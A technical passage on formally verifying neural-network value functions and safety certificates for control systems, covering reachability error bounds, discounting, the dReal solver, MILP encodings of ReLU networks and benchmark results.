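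An error bound ε means little without the scale and slope of the function. Multiplying |x|² − 0.5 by ten leaves the set unchanged, but an equally good network then has ten times the error, 2.43. The same error also moves the boundary further where the function is flat than where it is steep.

For the cart on the track, if |V − V*| ≤ ε, then every state with V ≤ −ε is safe. These states include all those with V* ≤ −2ε, so they are guaranteed to cover 97% of the true safe area when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0.243, the guarantee falls to 37%. This is less than the 59% covered by the disc, even though the disc candidate differs from V* by 0.5 at (0, 1).

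### Why the bound grows with the horizon

A residual is an error in a rate of change, and errors in a rate add up over time. A better proof could not remove this growth. For example, if the system never moves, then V* = h at all times, and the function V = h + ε2·τ has a residual of exactly ε2 and an error of exactly ε2·τ.

At the residual that Solanki and colleagues certified, the bound would exceed 0.5 after 2.1 seconds. Since |x|² − 0.5 is never below −0.5, even a perfect network would then have no states at level −ε, so the guaranteed inner set would be empty.

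Over an infinite horizon, a small residual does not bound the learned function's error. Suppose an uncontrolled system drifts right at 0.001 per second and the constraint is x ≤ 1. The function V = h = x − 1 satisfies the stationary equation up to a residual of 0.001. It marks every state with x ≤ 1 as safe, but the system eventually drifts past x = 1 from every one of them.

Liu gives a similar example for problems that add up a running cost while the system settles at a rest point. A continuous residual can be arbitrarily small everywhere and still accumulate to infinity along a trajectory. Liu fixes this by making the bound on the residual proportional to the running cost. If the residual is at most ε times that cost at every state, V is within a fraction ε of the true value. A reachability problem takes the value at the worst moment instead of a sum, so it has no running cost to use in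 such a bound.

### Discounting gives a bound, but for a different function

The usual way to get a finite bound without a horizon is to discount the future. This also has other attractions. According to *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025), a discount factor is needed to avoid solutions that are discontinuous or not unique. For a fixed policy π in discrete time, Yang and colleagues describe the common version, which replaces V(x) = max{h(x), V(f_π(x))} with

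V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ·max{h(x), V(f_π(x))},

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Call the right-hand side B[V]. If two functions differ by at most e everywhere, then B turns them into functions that differ by at most γe, so it is a contraction. It has exactly one solution, V_γ.

Suppose V misses the equation by at most r, and let e be its largest distance from V_γ. V is within r of B[V], and B[V] is within γe of B[V_γ], which is V_γ itself. Hence e ≤ r + γe, or

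e ≤ r/(1 − γ).

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, use this classical bound to choose between starting guesses for their algorithm. The error is at most the residual times 1/(1 − γ), a factor that acts as the horizon in steps. With a residual of 0.001, the error is at most 0.01 for γ = 0.9, 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and 1 for γ = 0.999.

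But the discounted value V_γ differs from the undiscounted value V*. Suppose h is −1 along a trajectory until the system hits something, after which h stays at 0.1. Then V* is 0.1 along the whole trajectory, while V_γ is 1.1·γⁿ − 1 at n steps before the violation. With γ = 0.9, V_γ is −0.01 one step before the violation, so the exact solution of the discounted equation marks a state as safe even though the system crashes on the next step. With γ = 0.99, it marks states ten or more steps before the violation as safe, and with γ = 0.999, states 96 or more steps before.

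These are the values of V_γ itself, so more accurate training cannot help. Yang and colleagues note that the 0-sublevel set of V_γ contains the true function's 0-sublevel set, which is the largest safe set for the policy. Any additional state in V_γ's set is therefore unsafe.

Akametalu and colleagues discount slightly differently and find that no single level of their function marks out the true set. They do derive a safe level by lowering the threshold by L(1 − e^(−λT)), where λ is the discount rate, if |h| never exceeds L and the worst moment always comes within a known time T. In their double-integrator test, with λ = 0.1 and T = 2, the threshold drops by 18% of L.

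One can also discount without changing the sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the constraint value at time t by e^(−λt) before taking the maximum or minimum over time. This factor is positive, so it cannot turn a violation into a non-violation, and the paper proves that the resulting operator is still a contraction. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) reports that the 0-sublevel set is also the same for every discount rate in tasks that combine reaching a goal with avoiding obstacles.

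This repairs the definition, but a learned approximation can still fail to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Along a trajectory that stays safe forever, h·e^(−λt) approaches zero from below, so its worst value over an infinite horizon is exactly 0. Every safe state therefore has the value 0, and states from which a violation is unavoidable have positive values that can be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation of 0.1 that lies 230 steps ahead has a value below 0.01. With a proven error bound of 0.01, the network's output cannot reliably distinguish such a state from a safe one. Lowering the threshold to −0.01 would exclude every state if the network were perfect.

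### What the set V ≤ −ε guarantees

If a proof shows only that the learned function V is within ε of the true undiscounted function V*, so that |V − V*| ≤ ε, then V* ≤ 0 wherever V ≤ −ε, and a safe control exists from every such state. If V was computed for a finite horizon, this guarantees safety only over that horizon.

The bound does not ensure that a controller can find this control from V. For the exact value function, Wang and colleagues obtain a safe control from the gradient: at each moment, pick the input that moves the system most strongly towards safety. But two functions can be close everywhere while their gradients differ greatly. Add a fine ripple to the value function of the cart:

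V(x) = V*(x) + 0.01·sin(1000·x2).

The error never exceeds 0.01, but the ripple changes the slope in the direction of x2 by up to 10. Suppose the cart starts at (0.4, 1), where V* = −0.1. Full braking would stop it at 0.9, inside the track. A controller that follows the gradient of V accelerates or brakes towards lower values of V, but the ripple creates a local minimum about every 0.006 units of speed. The speed gets stuck at the nearest minimum, close to 1, and the cart leaves the track 0.6 seconds later.

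The set V ≤ −0.01 is not invariant either. At the bottom of a ripple, the slope of V in the x2 direction is zero, so the control does not affect how V changes, while the cart's motion to the right makes V rise. If such a point lies on the edge of the set, the cart leaves the set under every control. The cart may still be safe, but V is no longer a proof of its safety.

A bound on the residual rules this out. At the bottom of a ripple near speed 1, V rises at a rate of about 1, so a solver would refute any residual bound below that. The safe control in the derivation above followed the gradient of V, so a certified residual bound covers that controller too. The bound also yields a certificate of the kind in the previous section, the function V + ε1 + ε2·τ, which satisfies both conditions for time-dependent functions exactly. A state with V(x, τ) ≤ −ε1 − ε2·τ therefore keeps satisfying this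 inequality as the time runs down. This does not prove that the set at any fixed τ is invariant, which a filter that runs indefinitely would need.

Liu obtains a comparable guarantee for the controller in his setting. For an inverted pendulum and a network with 400 hidden neurons, a verifier proved in 132 seconds that the residual is at most 0.022% of the running cost. The controller derived from the learned gradient therefore has a total cost at most 0.044% above the optimum.

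### Half the equation is enough for safety

Yang and colleagues verify inequalities because no trained network solves the equation exactly. Solanki and colleagues handle this by allowing a tolerance, but their conditions are still stronger than safety requires. The safety half of the derivation used only the lower bounds V(x, 0) ≥ h(x) − ε1 and ∂V/∂τ ≥ max{0, H} − ε2, not the corresponding upper bounds. Liu similarly observes that, for stability, an upper bound on the residual is enough to make V a valid certificate.

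An invariance proof omits the half of the equation it doesn't need and places no conditions on states outside the sublevel set. The network can be wrong about any state it classifies as unsafe, and inside the set it can take any values that satisfy the conditions. This explains how a crude function like the disc candidate can pass. If a filter only needs a set in which it can keep the system, proving that the network is close to V* adds a lot of unnecessary work.

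The two-sided bound adds an outer limit on the true safe set. If |V − V*| ≤ ε, that set contains every state with V ≤ −ε and lies within the set V ≤ ε. States with V > ε are therefore provably doomed, and those with −ε < V ≤ ε remain undecided.

An invariance proof does not show how much of the true safe set the certified set covers. The proof for the disc would be the same if the disc were the whole safe set, and a set with almost no states in it can also be proved invariant. If the certified set is small, an engineer cannot tell from the proof whether the network needs more training or the machine needs better brakes.

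At (0.5, 1.2), where the cart cannot stop in time, V* is 0.22. A learned function with a proven error of 0.1 is at least 0.12 there, which is enough to prove that the state is lost. With an error of 0.243, the learned value could be as low as −0.023, and the state could remain undecided.

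## How does the solver dReal check a learned value function?

Solanki and colleagues used dReal, a solver for formulas that contain sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions, to prove their error bound of 0.243. dReal can also check the conditions for a certified set. It accepts any smooth network and any dynamics that can be written as a formula, but it is slow, so researchers have mostly used it on networks with at most a few dozen neurons.

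### Why no solver can always give an exact answer

dReal is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, so it searches for states that satisfy a negated condition, such as "V(x) ≤ 0 and H + αV > 0". One part of the solver picks which alternative of each "or" in the formula should hold. Another part then checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once.

Some algorithms always find the right answer for formulas that contain only polynomials, though they can be extremely slow. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Because sin(πn) = 0 exactly when n is a whole number, a formula with sines can state that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

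This argument requires unbounded variables, whereas a verifier works inside a box, where every variable is bounded. Even there, a computer evaluates a sine only to finite precision, which can show that a quantity differs from zero but never that it equals zero. If a condition holds with no margin, computing more digits will not confirm it.

Gao and colleagues get round this by tolerating a small error in one of the two answers. They choose a number δ > 0 and weaken every inequality in the query by δ. For the barrier condition, the weakened query is

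V(x) ≤ δ and H(x, ∇V(x)) + αV(x) > −δ.

A delta-complete solver always stops with one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means no state satisfies the original query. "Delta-satisfiable" means some state satisfies the weakened query. When both are true, the solver may return either.

Their proof that such a solver exists uses a grid. They write each constraint as f(x) = 0, adding a variable if it is an inequality, and choose a grid so fine that no f changes by more than δ/4 between any state and its nearest grid point. They then compute every f at every grid point to within δ/8. If all the computed values at some point are below δ/2 in size, that point satisfies the weakened query. Otherwise, at each grid point some f is at least 3δ/8 in size, so it is at least δ/8 in size at all nearby states, and the original query has no solution.

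### Pruning and splitting boxes

Such a grid would be far too large in practice, so dReal works with boxes and cuts them finely only where it has to. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, describe the loop. It keeps a list of boxes, which at the start contains only the whole region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute, for each constraint, an interval that contains all its values on the box.
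2. Prune the box by cutting away parts where these intervals show that a constraint fails. If nothing remains, go on to the next box.
3. If the interval for some constraint is still at least δ wide, split the box in two and put both halves on the list.
4. Otherwise stop and return "delta-satisfiable" with this box.

If the list runs empty, the answer is "unsatisfiable".

The solver computes intervals using simple rules. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Pruning uses the same rules. Suppose x = y², with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were above 2, then y² would be above 4, but x is at most 2, so the solver cuts y down to [0, 2] without splitting any intervals.

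An "unsatisfiable" answer is exact because pruning removes only states that violate a constraint, and splitting removes none. A state that satisfied the whole query would therefore always remain in some box on the list, so the list would never become empty.

A "delta-satisfiable" result is weaker. The solver returns a box in which the interval for each f contains zero and is narrower than δ. So |f| < δ throughout the box, which satisfies the weakened query, but f need not equal zero anywhere in it.

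An "unsatisfiable" answer is guaranteed to be exact only if dReal's intervals are correct. While building dReal, its developers found that a standard C library returned a value above 10^53 for sin(−2.437592) when rounding upwards. Such an error can make an interval miss true values, and the solver might then discard a box that contains a violation. In the 2014 paper, Gao and colleagues therefore made dReal record its steps as a proof that a simpler program can check. They tested this on 916 inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. dReal proved 107 of them within five minutes each, and the checker confirmed 72 of those proofs. Checking can take much longer than solving. One inequality took 1.7 seconds to solve and 204 seconds to check.

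### One neuron by hand

Consider a system with one state variable that drifts away from zero unless the control holds it back:

x' = x + u, |u| ≤ 2, with the constraint |x| ≤ 1.

The candidate is a network with a single sine neuron, V(x) = 0.6 − sin(x + π/2), which equals 0.6 − cos x. Within the box |x| ≤ 1.5, its zero-sublevel set is |x| ≤ 0.927. V is 0.53 at both ends of the box, so the set lies inside it.

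The query contains the derivative of V, which a program must first write out as a formula. By the chain rule, V'(x) = −cos(x + π/2) = sin x. The best control pushes V down with full force, so

H = x·sin x − 2|sin x|.

With α = 1, the two queries are

0.6 − cos x ≤ 0 and |x| − 1 > 0;

0.6 − cos x ≤ 0 and x·sin x − 2|sin x| + 0.6 − cos x > 0.

In both queries, dReal uses the first inequality to prune the box to [−0.928, 0.928], rounded outwards. On that box, |x| − 1 is at most −0.072, so the first query is unsatisfiable.

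The second query takes more work. On the pruned box, x·sin x is at most 0.743, −2|sin x| is at most 0, and 0.6 − cos x is at most 0.001. The sum could be as large as 0.744, so the solver has to split. The halves [−0.928, 0] and [0, 0.928] give the same bound. Splitting the right half again gives:

- on [0, 0.464], at most 0.208 + 0 − 0.294 = −0.086;
- on [0.464, 0.928], at most 0.743 − 0.895 + 0.001 = −0.151.

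Neither box can contain a violation. The two boxes on the left give the same numbers, and the proof is complete after seven boxes.

The true maximum of the expression on the set is −0.4, but the first bound was 0.744. Interval arithmetic bounded x·sin x at the edge of the box and −2|sin x| at its centre, although x cannot be in both places at once. This loss of precision, called the dependency problem, arises whenever a variable occurs more than once, and it depends on how the formula is written. Writing the same H as |sin x|·(|x| − 2) gives a bound below 0.001 on the first box.

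### What to do with a false alarm

The cart's unit disc is a valid certificate, but a delta-complete solver may still falsely report a violation at (1, 0). V and H are both zero there, so that state satisfies the weakened query for every δ. The tilted ellipse has enough margin to avoid this. With α = 1 and any δ below 0.013, no state satisfies either weakened query, so dReal must certify the ellipse if given enough time.

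One can check whether an alarm is real by evaluating the original conditions at the returned state. If they don't confirm the violation, Gao and colleagues suggest trying again with a smaller δ. They also point out that even a false alarm shows that an error of size δ would break the certificate. During training, this check is often unnecessary. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) add every returned state to the training data, so a false alarm adds some training but cannot produce a wrong certificate.

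### From stability to safety certificates

Chang and colleagues used dReal to check neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a rest point and decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system settles there. Their method alternates between a learner, which trains the network and a controller, and dReal, which searches for states that violate these conditions. Because the query contains the network's derivative, they used tanh activations and excluded ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere.

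At the rest point the function and its rate of change are both zero, which causes the same false alarm as at (1, 0) on the disc. The query therefore excludes a small ball around that point, and the proof doesn't cover states inside it. dReal took 0.6 seconds on an inverted pendulum, 51 seconds on a hovering fan with six state variables and 458 seconds on balancing a two-link robot. For the last two, the conditions had to be relaxed slightly to keep dReal from running into numerical problems.

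*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) applied the same loop to safety, using dReal for some systems and Z3 for others. Both of Z3's answers are exact, but it cannot handle sines or exponentials, so the network and the dynamics must both be polynomial. The slowest condition to check was the one on the rate of change at the boundary, which involves a more complicated formula and a very thin region of states. The program therefore checks the simpler conditions first, and checks the boundary condition only if it finds no violations.

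The tool *FOSSIL* (2021) implemented this approach for Lyapunov and barrier functions. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extended it to discrete time and to tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. It can also train a controller along with the certificate. On one two-dimensional safety problem, the old version succeeded in five of ten runs and took 102 seconds on average, while the new one succeeded in every run and took 29 seconds. The networks tested were small, with at most 16 neurons per layer. On a safety problem with eight state variables, seven of ten runs succeeded. The average time was 124 seconds, about three quarters of it spent in the solver.

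### Five rounds on a value function

Solanki and colleagues used this loop to check how well a network solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For their double integrator, the network takes position, velocity and time as inputs. Its first layer adds powers of the inputs, such as their squares, which lets a smaller network fit the function. The next layer is a single hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. A program writes out the network and its derivatives as formulas, and dReal searches for a state and time at which the terminal error exceeds ε1 or the residual exceeds ε2 in magnitude. Each error can be positive or negative, so the query splits into at least four parts that run in parallel. When one part finds a counterexample, the others stop.

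Before the first check, they trained the network until its largest sampled residual stayed below 95% of ε2. They lowered the total error bound ε by 10% after every successful check. After the first counterexample, they retrained the network with a tenth of the samples drawn near that counterexample.

| Round | ε | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
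| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

After round 5, further training could not bring even the sampled error below the threshold, so 0.243 remained the best certified bound. The results of the three certified rounds are exact regardless of δ. Those rounds took 97% of the 2.7 hours of solver time.

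Refuting a bound is quicker than proving one because the solver can stop at the first bad box. To prove a bound, it has to discard every box, including those where the residual comes close to the threshold. Refutation takes longer as the bad region shrinks, which may be why round 5 took ten times as long as round 2.

Rounds 3 and 4 tested the same network, so the time doubled only because the threshold was tighter. Suppose the true residual in some area reaches 0.20. In round 3, ε2 was 0.257, so the solver could discard a box there even if its interval overestimated the residual by up to 0.057. In round 4, ε2 was 0.231, so the overestimate could be at most 0.031. The overestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the box, so the boxes in that area had to be about 1.8 times narrower along each of three axes, which makes about six times as many. The margin was presumably larger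 elsewhere, so the total time grew by a smaller factor.

### Why larger networks are hard to check

Adding layers makes the formulas grow quickly. With one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, the derivative with respect to one input is a sum of 16 cosines, each multiplied by a constant. With two such layers, it is a sum of 16 terms, each containing an outer cosine, 16 sines inside that cosine and 16 more cosines from the chain rule. Written out in full, this derivative has 16 × 33 = 528 sines and cosines, and a third layer raises the count to 12,816. A solver can save memory and time by storing repeated parts only once, but interval arithmetic still treats each occurrence as if it could vary independently.

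Polynomial networks have a similar problem, since two cubic layers in a row already give a polynomial of degree nine. Peruffo and colleagues kept the degree low by alternating polynomial layers with linear ones.

More repetition also makes the dependency problem worse. For example, on [0.4, 0.6], the true values of x − x² run from 0.24 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives [0.04, 0.44], which is 40 times too wide. Halving the box only halves the width of the computed interval. A better method evaluates the function at the centre of the box and uses bounds on the slope to limit how much the function can change from there. The slope 1 − 2x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and no point is more than 0.1 from the centre, so the values lie in 0.25 ± 0.02. Halving the box now makes the interval four times narrower. But for a condition that already contains the network's gradient, this method needs second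 derivatives, whose formulas are even longer.

Solver time grows with the number of state variables even when the network is very small. With a network of two linear neurons, Peruffo and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds for a linear system with four state variables, 1.3 seconds for six and 75 seconds for eight. Solvers such as dReal and Z3 also make little use of graphics processors, as Li and colleagues note, although they could bound the boxes on the list independently of one another.

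## How are ReLU value functions checked exactly in discrete time?

Much of dReal's difficulty comes from the gradient of V, which makes the formulas long, but the discrete-time conditions don't contain this gradient. For a fixed policy π, forward invariance depends only on the values of V at a state x and its successor f_π(x). Yang and colleagues check it by building one larger network from two copies of V. The first copy takes x as input, and the second takes f_π(x), which the larger network computes from x using the policy and the dynamics. The outputs are V(x) and V(f_π(x)), and a violation is a state where V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f_π(x)) > 0. For constraint satisfaction, the constraint function h replaces the second copy.

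Each ReLU neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(z, 0), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). The network is linear as long as no neuron switches between off and on. If the dynamics, the policy and h are also piecewise linear, so is the joined network. ReLUs can also express control limits exactly, since clipping a value v to the range from −U to U gives ReLU(v + U) − ReLU(v − U) − U.

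A solver can then treat the search for a violation as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### One neuron as four inequalities

The only nonlinear part of the network is the maximum in each neuron. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a compact way to write it. Suppose the weighted sum z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require of the output y that

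y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With l = −2 and u = 3, setting a = 1 turns the last two inequalities into y ≤ 3 and y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 also hold, y = z and z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. Setting a = 0 turns the same two inequalities into y ≤ 0 and y ≤ z + 2. Then y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. These are the only two cases, so the inequalities describe the neuron exactly.

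If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, so y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off, so y = 0. Neither case needs the variable a.

The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is fast to solve but allows outputs that the neuron can't produce. At z = 1, for example, the true output is 1, but a = 0.6 allows y to be as large as 1.8. The error grows with looser bounds. If we know only that z lies between −10 and 10, the linear program allows y up to 5.5 at z = 1.

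For a single ReLU, this relaxation is the tightest possible linear one, according to *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), but it is not the tightest when z is a weighted sum of several bounded inputs, as it is inside a network. A tighter set of inequalities exists for that case, but its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Good bounds reduce the work because they determine in advance whether some neurons are active and make the relaxation tighter for the rest. Tjeng and colleagues first bound every neuron with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs for better bounds only where the sign of z is still undetermined. Yang and colleagues use CROWN, which bounds the network above and below by linear functions.

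### A complete search by hand

For the whole network, the solver looks for a state x and values for all the neurons such that

- x lies in the box of states to be checked;
- each z is the right weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before;
- each neuron satisfies y = z, y = 0 or the four inequalities, depending on its bounds;
- V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f_π(x)) ≥ 0.

If no such values exist, forward invariance holds throughout the box. The problem needs no objective function, because any solution is a counterexample.

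Take the system from the previous section, x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 2 and the constraint |x| ≤ 1. Under the policy u = −2x and with time steps of 0.1 seconds, the next state is x + 0.1(x − 2x) = 0.9x. Let V(x) = |x| − 1, which is a network with two neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. The joined network has four: r1 and r2 for the outputs at x, and s1 and s2 for the outputs at 0.9x. On the box |x| ≤ 1.5, the solver has to satisfy

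r1 + r2 ≤ 1 and s1 + s2 ≥ 1.

The relaxed problem has a solution, for instance at x = 0. The true values of s1 and s2 there are both 0, but the relaxation lets each be as large as 0.675. The solver therefore has to split the problem into two cases, one with s1 on and one with s1 off.

If s1 is on, then x ≥ 0 and s1 = 0.9x. The relaxation still allows a sum above 1. For example, at x = 0.8, s1 is 0.72 and s2 can be as large as 0.315, which gives 1.035. The solver next splits on s2. If s2 is off, 0.9x must be at least 1, so x must be at least about 1.11. This case has no solution because r1 is at least x and r1 + r2 can't exceed 1. If s2 is on, x must also be at most 0, so x = 0 and the sum is 0, which means this case has no solution either.

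The half where s1 is off is the mirror image, so the proof takes seven linear programs. Four neurons have 16 combinations of on and off, but the solver needed only four cases, without splitting on r1 or r2. Recomputing the bounds after the first split would have reduced the total to three linear programs, because once x ≥ 0, the weighted sum of s2 cannot be positive, so s2 is off without a further split.

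This procedure is also a form of branch and bound, but the MILP solver splits on neurons, whereas dReal splits the box of states. Because there are finitely many neurons, the MILP solver must eventually finish, though N undecided neurons could require as many as 2^N cases.

### In what sense the answer is exact

The encoding represents the networks exactly. Apart from the strict inequality, the program has a solution if and only if the condition fails, so Yang and colleagues call the method sound and complete.

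Replacing ">" with "≥" causes a false alarm in the example. Constraint satisfaction holds trivially because h(x) = |x| − 1 is the same function as V. But the solver searches for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) ≥ 0, and it finds x = 1, where both are zero. A slightly smaller set, such as the one given by V(x) = |x| − 0.95, avoids this. A counterexample would then have to satisfy both |x| ≤ 0.95 and |x| ≥ 1, so the solver correctly finds none. Yang and colleagues likewise expect a little more training to shrink the set enough to remove such cases.

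Numerical tolerances have a similar effect. An optimiser such as Gurobi accepts solutions that violate an inequality by a tiny amount, so the second output has to stay below zero by some margin before the optimiser reports no violation. Integer variables have tolerances too. If the optimiser accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and the bound u is 1000, a neuron that should be off can return 0.01.

These tolerances enlarge the set of accepted solutions, so they can produce false alarms but don't hide real violations. Rounding errors inside the optimiser could still hide one, because it computes in floating point and normally returns "no solution" without a proof that another program could check. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competing tools.

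### Nine control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, Cersyve-9, which has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Every value network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The policies are fixed. Eight tasks use linear feedback with control limits, and the robot dog task uses a learned policy.

Several tasks contain sines, products or distances, which a MILP cannot express. Yang and colleagues replace nonlinear dynamics with a ReLU network the same size as the value network, and nonlinear constraints with a ReLU network that has two layers of 16 neurons. The proof is exact for these replacement networks, but it does not cover the difference between them and the real system.

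With learned dynamics, the invariance query contains two copies of the value network and one dynamics network, so it has 192 ReLUs plus a few for the control limits. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but each of their queries covers only small changes to one image, and over such a small region most neurons are always on or always off. When they computed the bounds over all possible images and restricted the query to small changes only afterwards, the average solving time for a classifier of handwritten digits rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A safety certificate has to cover the whole state space, so it cannot benefit from a small region in this way.

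All nine tasks ended with a verified network. The table gives the time of the final, successful check, with and without a training penalty that makes networks easier to verify. The last column covers the networks trained with the penalty and gives their true feasible rate, the share of truly safe states that the certified set contains. Yang and colleagues estimate this rate from random states, counting a state as safe if the policy, starting there, satisfies the constraint for 100 steps.

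| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Check without penalty | Check with penalty | True feasible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 30 s | 3.9 s | 0.96 |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 2,598 s | 11.6 s | 0.91 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 202 s | 1.4 s | 0.75 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | timeout | 2.9 s | 0.91 |
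| Cart-pole | 4 | nonlinear | timeout | 172 s | 0.40 |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 1,217 s | 48 s | 0.59 |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | timeout | 312 s | 0.87 |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 178 s | 5.5 s | 0.40 |

"Timeout" means that training after the first stage, including failed checks, took more than two hours. The other times exclude failed checks. The robot arm, for example, had 14 failed checks before the successful one, which took 5.5 seconds.

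The time a check takes doesn't depend only on the number of state variables. The robot arm has the most, but its check was over fifty times faster than the robot dog's. The arm's dynamics are linear, so its invariance query needs no dynamics network. The cart-pole has only four variables but nonlinear dynamics, and its check took almost three minutes.

These times are for single networks and can change a lot from one training run to the next. Clement and colleagues repeated the method on four of the tasks with retuned settings, different hardware and three random seeds. The final check took an average of 4 seconds for the pendulum, about the same as before, but 77 seconds for the unicycle and 47 for the robot arm, both several times longer than in the table. It took only 22 seconds for the cart-pole, with a standard deviation of 26. The true feasible rates were closer to the earlier ones,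 at 0.97 for the pendulum, 0.94 for the unicycle, 0.46 for the cart-pole and 0.49 for the robot arm.

### Training a network with fewer linear pieces

The penalty in the table is called activation pattern alignment. An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off, and each pattern that occurs in the state space corresponds to one linear piece of the network. A solver that splits on neurons in effect searches through these patterns, so a network with fewer of them should be faster to check.

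Most of the 2^64 conceivable on/off patterns of a value network's 64 neurons never occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat surface in the state space, and 32 such surfaces divide the space into at most 529 pieces in two dimensions, 41,449 in four, and about 1.15 million in six. The second layer divides these pieces further. The actual number of pieces depends on the network's weights, which training can influence.

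During the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues take each sampled state and add a little random noise to get a nearby state. They then compare the weighted sums of every hidden neuron at the two states. Call these sums z and z̃. If they have the same sign, the neuron is in the same position at both states and adds nothing to the penalty. If the signs differ, the product z·z̃ is negative, and the neuron adds

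min(z·z̃, 0) / min(c, −ε),

where c is the same product, but treated as a constant when the training program computes derivatives, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

For z = 0.3 and z̃ = −0.1, both products are −0.03 and the fraction is 1. The penalty therefore roughly counts the neurons that switch between the two states. Following the numerator's gradient pushes the product up towards zero, until the signs agree. A plain count would have no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a neuron changes sign.

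The penalty leaves alone neurons that already agree, whereas weight decay, a standard method, continually shrinks all weights. In the experiments, the penalty reduced the number of pieces about fivefold in dynamics networks and fourfold in value networks. Weight decay also reduced the number of pieces in value networks, but it increased the number in dynamics networks and made them less accurate. Weight decay still led to faster checks than the penalty on the double integrator, pendulum and cart-pole tasks.

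Yang and colleagues estimated the number of pieces by drawing a million random states and counting the different patterns that appeared. Across tasks and training methods, verification time grew roughly in proportion to this count. The relation can't be precise, because the check for lane keeping became 145 times faster while the count for value networks fell only fourfold on average. Lane keeping has no dynamics network, so a simpler one can't explain the difference. The counting method may explain part of it, since a million samples can reveal at most a million patterns. The count therefore understates the complexity of networks with very many pieces, which the penalty should help most.

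On the quadrotor, the final check took 2.9 seconds with the penalty, while training and checking together exceeded the two-hour limit without it. Too strong a penalty makes the learned dynamics less accurate and the certified sets smaller, because the network can no longer change slope where it needs to. A badly chosen penalty can therefore reduce accuracy or coverage, but it can't make the proof wrong, because the solver checks whatever network comes out of training.

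### Would a newer verifier be better?

Yang and colleagues chose MILP although faster verifiers for neural networks already existed. They argue that most of those verifiers were built for image classifiers, which have far more inputs and neurons than a safety certificate, and they cite earlier results in which plain MILP did better on small problems.

The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark of 12 Cersyve instances. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds and splits the problem where they are inconclusive, solved all 12, proving six networks valid and finding counterexamples for the other six. NeuralSAT solved ten and PyRAT solved eight. Counterexamples were easier to find than proofs. Even SobolBox, which mainly samples states and refines the worst ones, found all six counterexamples, but it proved no networks valid. The tools without a penalty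 for a wrong answer proved between zero and six networks valid.

This result shows that a newer tool can handle such certificates, but not that MILP was the wrong choice. α,β-CROWN itself switches to a MILP formulation for some smaller networks, using its own linear bounds for l and u.

Clement and colleagues compared the two verifiers, MILP and α,β-CROWN, more directly on the pendulum. They trained value networks with two layers of either 32 or 64 neurons, using each verifier with each of two ways of finding counterexamples during training. All eight combinations produced certified sets with average true feasible rates between 96.8% and 97.9%.

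The verifier made little difference to the number of training iterations either. With the counterexample search closest to that of Yang and colleagues, the smaller networks needed 2,014 iterations on average with MILP and 1,866 with α,β-CROWN, and the larger ones needed 965 and 906. With the other search, MILP needed slightly fewer iterations at both sizes. Every difference was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations.

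Doubling the width of the network had a bigger effect, cutting the number of iterations by half or more. A wider network can presumably correct a mistake in one place with less damage elsewhere. But it also doubles the number of neurons the verifier must handle, and Clement and colleagues report only iterations for this comparison, not solving times, so their results do not show which verifier is faster. The pendulum would also be a weak test of speed, because it has only two state variables and its final MILP check takes a few seconds with the smaller network.

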